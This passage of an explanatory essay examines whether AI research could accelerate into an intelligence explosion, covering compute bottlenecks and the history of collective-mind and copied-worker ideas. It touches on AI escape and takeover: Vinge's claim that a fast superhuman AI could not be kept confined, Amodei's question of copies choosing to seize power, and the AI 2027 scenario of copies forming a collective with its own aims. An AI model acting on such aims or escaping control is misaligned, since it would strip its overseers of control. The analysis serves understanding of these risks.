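Most of the central estimates of r are above 1, but most of the ranges include 1. Good's conclusion therefore depends on whether r is above 1, and researchers still cannot tell. Which side of 1 it falls on matters less than it may seem, though. If the first doubling takes six months, a thousandfold gain takes 49 months at r = 1.07 and 60 months at exactly 1. It takes 21 months with Epoch AI's figure for language models and more than ten years with the chess figure.

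In the model behind Tadepalli's estimate, an explosion requires returns above 1 on both AI's efficiency and the share of research tasks it has mastered. Efficiency determines how much research the chips can do on the tasks AI has already mastered. If AI didn't master a growing share of the tasks, the people doing the rest would eventually limit the pace of research. If it mastered nearly every task but became no more efficient, the same chips would have to cover more work.

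Tadepalli pools four measurements of efficiency. The most direct is the compute needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions, which fell about 3.2-fold a year. The pooled figure is about 2.5-fold a year, while staff at the leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold. For the share of tasks, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons and gets a return of 3.45, well above the threshold of 1. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulated combinations of the uncertain inputs. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges chosen to span the published evidence.

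The rate of efficiency growth accounts for 45% of the uncertainty, more than all the other inputs together. One of Tadepalli's four measurements of it is only about 9% a year. Gundlach and colleagues obtained this figure by retraining older model designs with and without particular innovations. They found that almost all of the efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 came from changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training. This is a serious problem for a software-only explosion, which assumes that compute stops growing. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers may have found methods that suit large scales because they were scaling up, and might find different ones if compute stayed fixed. No historical data can test this, since compute has never stayed fixed for long.

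### Do ideas get too hard to find?

Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence, but he objects to what supporters assume about growth after that. Sustained accelerating growth is rare, so he asks for strong evidence before anyone expects it to continue across many orders of magnitude. For example, a well-known extrapolation of accelerating population growth, published in 1960, projected an infinite world population in 2026.

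Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Developed countries spent over 60% more on agricultural research in 1991 than in 1971, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%. In semiconductors, research productivity fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, so keeping up Moore's law, the doubling of transistor counts about every two years, took 18 times the effort. He argues that AI researchers would face the same decline because the problems get harder no matter who works on them.

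This evidence is strong, but r already accounts for it. In the table above, each doubling takes more research than the last even when r is 2, but growth still accelerates because the number of researchers rises faster than the difficulty. The semiconductor figures support the case for an explosion. Forty-three years of Moore's law is about 21 doublings, while an 18-fold rise in effort is just over four, which makes r about 5. If transistors had been able to do semiconductor research in proportion to their number, and to build their own factories, their number would have grown explosively.

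The same arithmetic applies to Thorstad's dispute with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defined a system's rate of improvement as the design effort applied to it divided by its "recalcitrance", the effort needed to add one unit of intelligence. He assumed that recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, because he believed computing had doubled every 18 months under roughly constant effort. Thorstad is right that the effort was far from constant, but he also says that the recalcitrance of hardware must have been rising. The effort needed for each percentage gain did rise, but Bostrom's definition uses the effort needed for each added unit. Transistor counts rose millions of times over while effort rose 18-fold, so recalcitrance by that definition fell steeply, though not quite as steeply as Bostrom assumed.

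Thorstad has a better answer, which is that intelligence does not grow in proportion to transistor counts. If it did, computers would be 33 million times as intelligent as they were fifty years ago. Exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction. Again, this is partly due to the scale used, since chess ratings are logarithmic and each equal increase multiplies the odds of winning by the same factor. Thorstad also said that nobody had offered a plausible measure of performance that rises exponentially. METR's time horizon, published the following year, is one, and Tadepalli reports that it has doubled every 131 days since 2023. But compute was growing too, and software accounts for only about 46% of the rise in the time horizon.

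Physical limits are a weaker objection to a software explosion than to other kinds. The limits Thorstad describes mostly affect hardware: transistors only about ten atoms across, chips that overheat, and factories that cost billions of dollars. In a software explosion, the software improves while the hardware stays the same. Software has limits too, though no one knows how far away most of them are. Cunningham and colleagues note that code already achieving 50% of a chip's maximum performance can become at most twice as efficient. And if nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time can be eliminated but the rest can't be reduced, the algorithm can become at most ten times faster. They expect such effects to cause "growth spurts" that stall when the unimproved part dominates the running time.

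Chalmers thought it unlikely that evolution had happened to stop close to the upper limit of intelligence. That is plausible, but it only shows that greater intelligence than ours is possible, not how fast machines could reach it. Thorstad's case succeeds against confident predictions of machines as far beyond people as people are beyond mice. It is much weaker against the possibility of a thousandfold gain in efficiency that then levels off, which would still be an enormous change.

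### Compute for experiments

AI research also needs experiments. Testing a new training method means training a model with it, which takes chips. If the supply is fixed, a large number of automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting for chips.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily research labour can replace compute. Let K be the compute for experiments and L the research labour, human or automated, with both equal to 1 at the start. If they have equal weight, research output is

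R = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. With K still at 1, output can never exceed (½)^(1/ρ), which equals 2^(σ/(1 − σ)). This ceiling is 2 for σ = 0.5 and 2⁵, or 32, for σ = 5/6 (about 0.83). At σ = 1 the formula becomes √(KL), and output has no ceiling when σ is 1 or higher.

| Research labour | Output if σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
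|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 6.0 | 10 | 35 |
| 1 million times | 2.0 | 24 | 1,000 | 320,000 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 32 | no limit | no limit |

A ceiling on how much research can speed up rules out an explosion in the strict sense unless ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu (2025) derive this condition in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* and find it fairly implausible. If it held, a fixed team of human researchers could set off an explosion. But even with a ceiling of 32 times the old pace, a laboratory could do in one year the research that used to take about three decades.

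Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure σ, using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that time, and a company that can easily replace one with the other should respond by using far more compute per researcher. On this basis they estimated σ at 2.58, which implies that compute would not be a bottleneck.

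Leading models keep growing, and an experiment on a small model may not show what will happen in a large one. They therefore replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its leading models, and the estimate became −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

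The data do not show which of the two is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. They acknowledge that this in effect holds the number of large experiments constant. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. The more optimistic result is also fragile, since it fell to 0.89, just below the threshold, when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute in another way.

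Later work has not produced a better measurement. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive and propose that laboratories give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. Tadepalli's model leaves out compute for experiments, so the 49% figure does not account for this bottleneck. There is some indirect evidence from OpenAI, which said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, though the share may have started very small. A company badly short of compute for experiments would be unlikely to make this change unless the AI's work was very valuable.

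Forethought replies that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Whitfill and Wu point out that this doesn't help if the experiments have to match the leading models, because those models improve with the same algorithms and an experiment still takes the same fraction of the available compute. The disagreement is therefore about how well researchers can predict the behaviour of large models from small ones. Automated researchers might get better at such predictions, and at choosing which experiments to run.

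Training time raises a similar difficulty. With r = 2 and a first doubling of six months, the tenth doubling lasts about eight days, less time than it takes to train a leading model. Forethought suggests that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. That would keep the loop going but leave less of each gain for making models more capable.

### Contact with real problems

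A laboratory can test a faster algorithm quickly, but most tasks people want AI to do give slower and less certain feedback. AI systems might therefore become extraordinarily good at improving scores on AI benchmarks and remain mediocre at everything else. This is Chalmers's correlation failure. Cunningham and colleagues express it mathematically by separating the "narrow" capabilities that improve algorithms from the "broad" ones that produce economic value. Only the narrow ones appear in their condition for a self-sustaining loop, so the loop could accelerate while the broad capabilities lagged behind. They consider this more likely in the near term than an acceleration in both.

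The objection therefore limits the scope of an intelligence explosion but does not rule one out. Chalmers replied that a system that is poor at some task may still be good at designing another system that does it well. Cunningham and colleagues give a possible example, in which narrow systems discover methods that let models learn from far less experience and keep learning after their release. Such methods would make slow feedback less of a handicap, but it is unknown whether narrow systems could discover them.

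Slow feedback could also weaken the loop. Research includes deciding which questions are worth pursuing, and it may take months to find out that a choice was bad. Cunningham and colleagues report a comparison by Anthropic in which its Claude Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the previous year's models. But AI still failed at designing evaluations in METR's November tests. Some researchers also believe that much of the apparent progress in algorithms is really progress in data. If so, training data may be a bottleneck too.

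Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated the strength of the whole loop. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Judging from past models, one more point on the index takes about 15% more efficiency. With r at about 1, that gain takes about 15% more research effort. The loop therefore sustains itself only if each new point makes AI research at least about 15% more productive.

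To estimate how much each point adds to productivity, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers estimated that its models had made them about four times as productive by the end of this period, which is a compounded gain of 9% per point. The researchers think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If so, the loop was at most a little over half as strong as it needed to be.

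The 9% is an average, and the latest points probably add more than the earlier ones. METR's later finding that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast is consistent with a strengthening loop, but it doesn't show that the loop has passed the threshold. A self-sustaining loop has to accelerate without additional chips or staff, and the leading laboratories have been adding both.

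## Where does the picture of many cooperating minds come from?

Equations for an intelligence explosion represent automated researchers only as a number, so it makes no difference whether the researchers resemble colleagues in a laboratory or parts of a single mind. These two ideas have largely separate histories. Novelists imagined minds that joined together, while the economist Robin Hanson asked what would happen to wages if employers could copy a skilled worker.

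### Minds that merge

In *We, Borg*, an essay from the late 1990s, Sandberg traces group minds in science fiction to two novels that Olaf Stapledon published in the 1930s. In *Last and First Men*, a future species wants to create a mind greater than its own, but a single brain can't safely grow beyond a certain weight, so the species links many specialised brains by radiation. In *Star Maker*, a swarm of insect-like creatures forms one mind, which can no longer attend to its own farming and industry, much as people can't attend to their digestion. The individual creatures do this work consciously but don't understand its purpose.

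Vinge brought similar ideas into his 1993 essay on the singularity. He argued that nobody could keep even a weakly superhuman machine, one with a human-like mind that merely runs fast, locked up. A prisoner who thought a million times faster than the jailers would live through nearly two years for each minute of theirs, and would eventually find a way out. Such a machine would still have a single mind of a familiar kind, but Vinge thought a strongly superhuman intelligence would probably be a "society of mind", the AI researcher Marvin Minsky's term for a mind made up of many simpler parts. Some of the parts might be as capable as a person.

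At the end of the essay, Vinge imagined such minds communicating at many different rates, some far higher than speech or writing allows. He asked what happens "when pieces of ego can be copied and merged", and when self-awareness can grow or shrink to suit the problem. He suggested that the rate of communication might determine where one self ends and another begins. For him, merging was a main reason the world after the singularity would be so strange. He argued that ordinary ideas of good and evil assume isolated, unchanging minds with only thin connections between them. He proposed no mechanism for merging or communication of this kind, and he was not describing a workforce that would cure diseases.

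Vinge also proposed a more modest kind of group: a team of people on a computer network, treated as a "combination organism" with rules of order invented for it. In a talk in 2012 he called such groups "group minds" and suggested classifying them by features such as size (from two people to seven billion), speed of response, who governs them and how they fail. Their members are people who remain entirely separate. He was hopeful about these groups, but he worried that people would hand over moral responsibility to them, and that a government might encourage a huge nationalistic group mind and then lose control of it.

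Sandberg examined the merged kind as an engineering problem. He borrowed the word "borganism", which fans of *Star Trek* had coined after the Borg, a fictional species whose members share one mind. A borganism is an organisation of formerly independent beings who have merged their wills into one collectively conscious being. Its character would depend mostly on how much information its units exchange and which units are connected to each other.

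Sandberg estimated that speech and body language carry about 10 to 100 bits a second. The two halves of a human brain, which normally form one mind, can exchange something like ten billion bits a second through the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins them. He thought two brains would probably need a link of about this speed to become truly parts of the same mind, though he expected the transition to be gradual. The figure is very uncertain. It is a theoretical capacity, and he noted that some researchers put the rate of conscious thought at only about 100 bits a second, so a much slower link might be enough.

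Connecting every unit to every other soon becomes impractical. A million units would need about 500 billion links. If each unit had to spend a thousandth of its time communicating with each of the others, total output would peak at about 500 units, which would do as much work as 250 units working full time. With 1,001 units, no unit would have any time left for work. Sandberg considered sparser networks, such as a hypercube, in which each of about a million units has only 20 direct links and a message can reach any other unit in at most 20 steps. He also considered hierarchies, in which small groups form larger minds that exchange only summaries.

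A borganism would also have weaknesses. Harmful ideas could spread through it very quickly, and units that kept some independence might live off the work of the rest. It might suppress dissent and lose touch with reality, though it might be less prone to groupthink than a human committee because its units could inspect the reasoning behind one another's opinions. Sandberg also pointed out that single cells and solitary animals still outnumber multicellular bodies and insect colonies, so merging evidently does not always win.

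### How minds might join

*Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012) gives the most detailed technical proposal. It defines a coalesced mind as one formed when two or more separate minds merge until whatever one can consciously recall, the others can too. Its example is an economist who merges with a physicist. There may be a connection between the two subjects that only someone with a deep knowledge of both would notice. In conversation, neither would know which parts of their own subject to explain, but a merged mind could notice the connection itself.

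They described three routes:

- **A direct link between brains.** The corpus callosum contains 200 to 250 million fibres, and Sotala and Valpola thought that joining two people would take at least millions of connections. An implant that let a person control a robotic hand in 2006 had 96 electrodes.
- **An exocortex.** This would be an artificial extension that works as part of the brain. Each person would first grow used to their own, over months or years, and people could then connect their exocortices to one another.
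- **Emulation.** If both brains already ran as software on one computer, engineers could add a connection between a neuron in one and a neuron in the other, much as they could between two neurons in the same brain.

When surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the two halves of the brain behave like two minds, each with its own knowledge and attention. Sotala and Valpola expected that directly linking two brains would do the reverse and leave a single mind with one focus of attention. The pair would know more than either person did, but they could no longer think about two things at once. The exocortex is meant to solve this problem by keeping several trains of thought separate while they share the same memories.

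It assumes three things about the cortex, the brain's outer layer. The first is that nearly all of it runs variations of one algorithm, so engineers wouldn't have to reproduce hundreds of different ones. The second is that scientists understand fairly well how different areas settle on a common focus of attention, by competing and by reinforcing one another's interpretations. The third is that the cortex can already move memories between areas, so memories would gradually spread into the device.

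There is some good evidence for the first assumption. When researchers rerouted nerve fibres from the eyes of young animals to the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing, that area developed visual representations. The second assumption is harder to accept. The areas of one brain learn to interpret one another's signals as they develop together, and nobody has shown that two adult brains with different histories could do the same. Emulated brains would not need surgery, but they would still need to learn to interpret each other's signals. Sotala and Valpola called their proposal speculative and said they had passed over many details.

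They also argued that merging would solve a problem of cooperation. Members of a large group have a reason to do less than their share, because each can hope that the others will reach the goal anyway. Two minds that fully merged would have no separate interests, and neither could betray the other. Even minds with different goals might merge as a kind of treaty. A mind devoted to Finland's economic interests might join one devoted to Sweden's, and the merged mind would pursue both countries' interests.

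But the minds would have to trust each other before they merged, when betrayal was still possible. An enemy might build a flawed mind to join a group and damage it. Two minds might discover only after merging that they wanted different things. Sotala and Valpola left open whether memories can pass from one mind to another without values passing too. If memories can't, even sharing knowledge would put a group's aims at risk.

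### Copies that stay separate

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) started from a different technology, brain emulation. He supposed that AI would prove so difficult that people would learn to scan a brain first. Engineers would model each small unit of the brain and its connections without understanding how the whole produced thought, just as programmers can move software to a new type of computer without understanding how the software works. The emulation would act like the person whose brain they had scanned, and people could copy it.

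Hanson's main example is a contract lawyer. Suppose an emulated lawyer doesn't mind whether more people like her exist, and an investor offers to pay for a copy. She agrees if she expects the copy to earn enough to make its life worth living. The same reasoning applies to each further copy, so she keeps agreeing until the wage for contract law falls to the lowest she would accept. There are then more lawyers than before, but a large share of them are copies of her, and most of the other lawyers have lost their jobs.

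These copies are competitors. They start out identical, but their experiences soon differ. Hanson expected some families of copies to be very loyal and others to "fight constantly". He thought a member of a million-copy family would try especially hard to be different from the rest. To keep copies honest, he suggested ordinary financial pressure, such as lenders turning away anyone whose copy had deliberately defaulted. He also proposed copying whole teams that worked well together. A family of copies would have less varied ideas, a disadvantage in creative work, but standardised workers could more easily build a reputation in a field such as contract law.

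Hanson mentioned merging copies only as something that might become possible once people understood the brain well enough to modify it. He thought this would end the era he was describing, and that anything beyond it was particularly hard to predict. His economy therefore has no hivemind, and its workers are at most weakly superhuman in Vinge's terms.

More than twenty years later, Hanson described this economy in detail in his book *The Age of Em* (2016). An employer could train one emulation, or "em", for a job and copy it a million times, and the world economy might double every few weeks. He told Gizmodo that one good lawyer could become "a billion copies who are all good lawyers".

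According to Sotala and Valpola, most earlier work also assumed that copies would remain separate. Sandberg, an early exception, suggested that one person could develop into a borganism by copying themselves, because the copies would start with the same values, goals and personality. He added that this would depend on the person, since "some people might not get along with themselves". Carl Shulman later used the term "superorganisms" for groups of related emulations whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group.

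### Three forms of superintelligence

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) covered both traditions. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarises the three forms of superintelligence he describes. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system across many general fields. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, just as people can do work that other animals can't. Speed superintelligence resembles Vinge's weak superhumanity, and quality superintelligence resembles his strong superhumanity.

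Bostrom thought each form could eventually create the others, so all three could indirectly reach the same results, but they differ in what they do well at first. A collective is best at work it can divide into parts and do in parallel, and it improves when it gains members or organises them better. The guide gives finding a fact on the internet as an example of how speed differs from numbers. A person working at ten times normal speed finds the fact ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once find it only a little sooner than one would.

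This suggests that a fast mind could do anything a comparable collective could, without the communication overhead. The guide considers one possible exception, a group whose members have different knowledge and approaches. But a single fast mind could also try different approaches one after another.

The definition of a collective superintelligence compares a system with others that exist at the time. Bostrom accepted that present-day humanity could count as approaching superintelligence by the standards of the Pleistocene, when people lived in small bands. A collective superintelligence may be a closely merged hivemind, but it may also be a loose organisation, like humanity, whose members disagree about a great deal.

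Bostrom listed two advantages of digital minds that people often treat as one. Copying could give them well-matched goals, and some kinds of AI could share memories, though copying alone wouldn't let them do so.

### The country of geniuses

The current form of the picture comes mainly from Amodei's October 2024 essay. Amodei defined "powerful AI", the inhabitants of his country of geniuses, by six properties:

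1. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, and can prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels.
2. It can use whatever a person working remotely can use, including text, audio, video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet.
3. It can spend hours, days or weeks on a task by itself, asking for clarification when it needs to, like a capable employee.
4. It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
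5. Millions of copies can run at once, each much faster than a person.
6. The copies can work on unrelated tasks, or collaborate "in the same way humans would".

The sixth property places Amodei closer to Hanson than to Stapledon. Nothing on the list requires the copies to share memories or lose their separate identities. He suggested that some groups might receive extra training for particular jobs. This training would change their weights, so they would no longer be exact copies of the others. Amodei also wanted to avoid a science-fiction tone, and cited uploaded minds as an example of something that makes people take such claims less seriously.

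Amodei returned to the image in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He asked readers to imagine a country of "say, 50 million people", each much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027, and to think about it as a national security adviser would. The number was part of a thought experiment, but the headline of *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) presented it as a prediction that every AI cluster would have the brainpower of 50 million Nobel Prize winners.

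Amodei admitted that the comparison with a country was imperfect, because the geniuses might have almost any motives, from complete obedience to something quite alien. He also describes them sometimes as many individuals and sometimes as a single agent. When he considers misuse, a terrorist might recruit or manipulate "some of the people" in the country. When he considers a takeover, he asks what the country's intentions are and what would happen if "it chose to" seize power. A country of 50 million independent people doesn't choose anything in that sense unless it has a government or its people agree to a remarkable degree. Amodei may be using ordinary shorthand, like saying that France wants something, but this makes it easy to move from many minds to one without giving a reason.

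*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, falls between the two pictures. In it, hundreds of thousands of copies of an AI researcher work inside one company. The copies run separately but come to act as a collective with its own aims, and a later generation is close to a true hivemind. The automated firm that Dwarkesh describes is also somewhere in between.

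### What each version has to assume

| Source | Members | What they share |
|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | Parts of strongly superhuman minds | Pieces of the self, to a varying extent |
| Sandberg | Linked people, machines or copies | Thoughts and will, though units may keep some individuality |
| Hanson | Copies of scanned people | Their past up to the moment of copying |
| Sotala and Valpola | Linked or emulated brains | Memories and aims, and sometimes attention |
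| Bostrom | Any minds; copies are one case | For copies, matching goals and, in some designs, memories |
| Amodei | Copies of an AI model | Their training |
| *AI 2027* | Copies of an AI model | Aims, and eventually almost everything |

The country version makes fewer assumptions. Each copy has to be very capable by itself, the work has to divide into parts, and the copies need a reason to pursue the same goals. They can then organise themselves as people do, with managers, written records and checks on one another's work. Such arrangements work in companies and universities, but the reading-group guide notes that large organisations seem slow-moving compared with the people in them. Faster members would help, but brilliant members alone wouldn't make an organisation act almost as one.

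A true hivemind needs everything on that list except the managers, and much more. Each copy has to share what it learns in a form the others can use, without taking up all their time. The copies have to keep the same aims as their experiences differ, or keep correcting one another. They also need some protection against a mistake or a malicious message that spreads to all of them at once. Identical weights don't provide any of this by themselves, but they may make it easier, since copies of a model start with the same internal representations, whereas two brains would have to learn each other's.

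Minds can share one of these things without the others. A loyal family of emulations might have common aims but separate memories, and rival groups might use the same memories for opposite ends. Pooling identity also has a drawback that the country version avoids. If a million copies merged so completely that they had one set of opinions and one focus of attention, they would be a single mind with a very large memory, and its conclusions would not count as agreement among a million geniuses.

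## Why might copies of one mind coordinate better than people do?

People in large organisations spend a lot of time on coordination. They train newcomers, attend meetings, write reports and check that colleagues do what they promised. Dwarkesh's essay on automated firms mostly lists reasons why a company staffed by copies would need much less of this work. The essay concerns future AI that can do basically anything a person can, and he has 25% confidence in the picture as a whole.

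### What copying would save

Copying would remove most of the cost of training people and putting teams together. A copied team would know its work and its members' habits from its first day.

Dwarkesh thinks management would change even more. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can't personally supervise 200,000 employees, so he relies on some 30,000 middle managers, and the reports that reach him leave out a great deal. An AI chief executive could replace those managers with copies of itself, which would review every change to the company's code and answer every customer. Whole companies might multiply in the same way. Dwarkesh quotes the essayist Gwern Branwen, who argues that successful companies don't reproduce because nobody can copy the people in them.

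Shared aims would remove what economists call the principal-agent problem. An employee (the agent) may want something different from the employer (the principal), such as a promotion or an easier week, and the employer can't see everything the employee does. Companies respond with bonuses, supervision and audits, which all cost money. Dwarkesh expects the problem to vanish inside a firm of copies but to get worse between the firm and its shareholders, because the AI managers would know nearly everything about the business while the shareholders would know as little as they do now. He also assumes that the original wanted the firm to succeed. If it wanted a promotion instead, its copies would compete with each other for the same post.

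People communicate slowly because they have to put their thoughts into words, and the listener has to guess what the words leave out. Copies of a neural network could send one another the numbers that pass between its layers, known as latent representations. The copies would all interpret those numbers identically because they have the same weights. Dwarkesh adds that firms might still prefer short messages in words or similar symbols, because compressing an idea forces the sender to work out what matters in it.

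Some evidence suggests that similar models understand each other better, even when they use ordinary words. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) paired 23 fairly small models with one another and with themselves, making 276 pairs. They measured how similarly the two models in each pair represented the same texts internally. One model then chose a secret word and gave a one-word hint, and the other had to guess the word. The most similar pairs guessed about 66% more words correctly than the least similar. But the same kind of similarity also made stories and poems less varied.

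Merging copies would preserve the knowledge that organisations lose when experienced people leave or never manage to pass on what they know. Dwarkesh imagines a central mind, "mega-Sundar", that sends out specialised copies and absorbs what they learn through written summaries, shared latent representations or direct changes to its weights. Summaries are the most familiar of these methods, but they leave things out, as a manager's reports do. Dwarkesh doesn't explain how to combine the experience of millions of copies without losing or corrupting some of it, and much of his picture depends on this.

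### How large would such a firm become?

Dwarkesh uses the economist Ronald Coase's theory of the firm to ask whether one company of copies would take over the whole economy. Coase held that companies exist to reduce transaction costs, the costs of finding people, agreeing terms and enforcing agreements. For example, it is cheaper for a business to keep employees than to hire everyone afresh on the open market each morning. By this theory, firms grow as it becomes cheaper to organise work internally. Dwarkesh concludes that firms of copies would probably be much larger than today's.

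Coase's argument, though, depends on how the cost of organising work inside the firm compares with the cost of buying it outside. AI lawyers and negotiators could make outside contracts far cheaper too, and firms might then have less reason to grow. Dwarkesh gives a different reason to doubt that a single firm would absorb everything. Internal plans need some outside measure of success, which profits and losses now provide, and a company that grew too large could drift from what its customers want without noticing.

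### Shulman's superorganisms

It is also hard to know whether people can be trusted. An employer can't fully know a new employee, and one who was loyal last year may not be loyal now. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that brain emulations could largely avoid this problem. The operators would save an emulation's state and test it exhaustively with psychological tests and staged situations. They could also inspect its software. Every copy of the saved state would start with the loyalties that the tests had revealed. The operators would delete each copy after a short time, before experience could change its values, and start a fresh one.

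The same procedure would make emulations more productive. People work much better when they aren't tired, bored or distracted. An operator could save an emulation at its peak, run a copy for each short job and delete the copy afterwards. For a longer job, the operator would let the emulation learn the background before saving and copying it. Shulman thought this might increase output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. Operators could also try different teaching methods on thousands or millions of copies, use the best performers as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest.

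All this requires the members of a superorganism to accept deletion for the sake of the group's aims. Shulman thought suitable people already exist. Someone who believes psychological continuity is what matters in survival might regard being deleted and replaced by a copy from the night before as no worse than forgetting an evening of heavy drinking. In a survey he cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere, while slightly fewer thought the person dies. As Shulman noted, the survey question concerned a person's successor, not copies living side by side. Other people might accept deletion as soldiers accept the risk of death.

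Shulman thought the market would select for superorganisms, so no one would have to plan for them. As in Hanson's economy, copying would push wages down until they barely covered the cost of the computers that ran the emulations. A group with even a modest productivity advantage could then outbid the others for computers, and emulations that cared mainly about themselves could no longer afford to run. A government might forbid superorganisms, but with economies doubling in weeks, its country could soon fall behind one that allowed them.

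He also expected superorganisms to be more willing to fight. Suppose a first strike would destroy an enemy, but the enemy's retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. That would be a catastrophe for ordinary individuals, but no worse than the usual deletions for a superorganism that could soon replace the lost members.

The political results could be very good or very bad. Copies of one tested state of a mind could staff an entire army, police force and civil service, with up to one copy watching each resident. A government could use them to enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction, to protect a liberal constitution, or to create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism" whose ruler would not have to worry about the loyalty of guards, as human dictators do.

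Shulman also described how two states that distrust each other could enforce a treaty. Teams made up of copies from both sides would inspect both countries. Any member could raise the alarm, but messages would have to be short and public so that nobody could hide a code in them. Operators would regularly reset the inspectors to their saved states to keep them from carrying military secrets home. If more states joined, the arrangement could grow into a "singleton", a single authority able to control competition across the world. Shulman thought this could prevent a race in which emulations, to survive, gave up everything people value. It would also make that authority's values enormously important.

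### Hanson's reply

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, the economist Robin Hanson replies that sharing values is harder, and achieves less, than Shulman supposes. Evolution and human history have produced strong loyalty on small scales, within one brain or one team, but much less within a species or a nation. Even minds with perfectly matched values may coordinate badly. Hanson thinks Shulman imagines values as a small file that every part of a system can easily store. In a large mind, he argues, values may be hard to separate from everything else, and parts that adapt to different local conditions will tend to diverge.

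He also thinks frequent deletion would hold back innovation. Copies assigned to different jobs would learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge what they learned into one mind. A single template that did well on average could be much worse at each job than a specialist. He argues that property rights, contracts and trade could deliver most of the gains from coordination cheaply. For example, an emulation could agree before being copied that the copy's life would end when the copy could no longer pay for its computer.

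Hanson's point about innovation shows a conflict between Shulman's proposal to delete copies and Dwarkesh's proposal to merge them. Deletion keeps values fixed but discards experience, while merging keeps the experience and any change in values that came with it. A firm that merged its copies every week would have a new, untested mind each week, and repeating the tests would remove the advantage of testing once. Hanson's case for contracts is weaker where no court can enforce them, as with the states for which Shulman designed the treaty scheme.

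Hanson grants that workers copied from one highly trained emulation would coordinate somewhat better than strangers, but he does not think shared values would make coordination effortless. He expects the improvement to make organisations rather larger than today's, but not to produce one that spans a civilisation.

### A prisoner's dilemma with a copy

Copies might also cooperate without sharing any aims, simply because they think alike. The usual example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. These are the first player's points:

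| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 2 | 0 |
| **First player defects** | 3 | 1 |

Suppose the other player cooperates with probability q, whatever the first player does. Cooperating is then worth 2q points on average, and defecting is worth 3q + (1 − q) = 2q + 1, which is always one point more. If both players reason this way, both defect and get 1 point each, though each would get 2 if both cooperated.

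If the other player is an exact copy in exactly the same situation, the two will almost certainly choose alike. If p is the probability that they do, cooperating earns an average of 2p points, and defecting earns p + 3(1 − p), or 3 − 2p. Cooperating is therefore better when p is above 3/4. At p = 1, it earns 2 points, while defecting earns 1.

Philosophers disagree about whether that second calculation is a good guide to action. Evidential decision theorists accept it because a decision to cooperate is evidence that the copy has also decided to cooperate, but causal decision theorists reject it because one player's choice has no effect on the other's. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains, they hold that people should choose an act for what it brings about, not because it is evidence of a good outcome.

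The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued that if reasoning led him to cooperate, it would lead every equally rational person to cooperate too (quoted in the online essay *Hofstadter's Superrationality*). He denied that this involved any mystical causation. He called this way of reasoning "superrationality" and defended it in columns including *Dilemmas for Superrational Thinkers, Leading Up to a Luring Lottery* (1983).

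Whichever side of the dispute is right, being copies helps minds cooperate only if the original reasons evidentially or superrationally. Two copies of a mind that reasons causally will both defect, and being identical makes them more reliable in doing so.

If the copies had shared aims, the dispute wouldn't matter. Suppose each copy wants the highest total for the pair, and that total is 4 points when both cooperate, 3 when one does and 2 when neither does. Each copy then adds one point by cooperating, whatever the other does, so there is no dilemma. But copying a mind doesn't turn its selfish aims into shared ones. Copies that want malaria to end all want the same outcome, whereas copies that each want to be rich compete for the same money, like the emulated lawyers who drive down one another's wages.

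### How alike do copies have to be?

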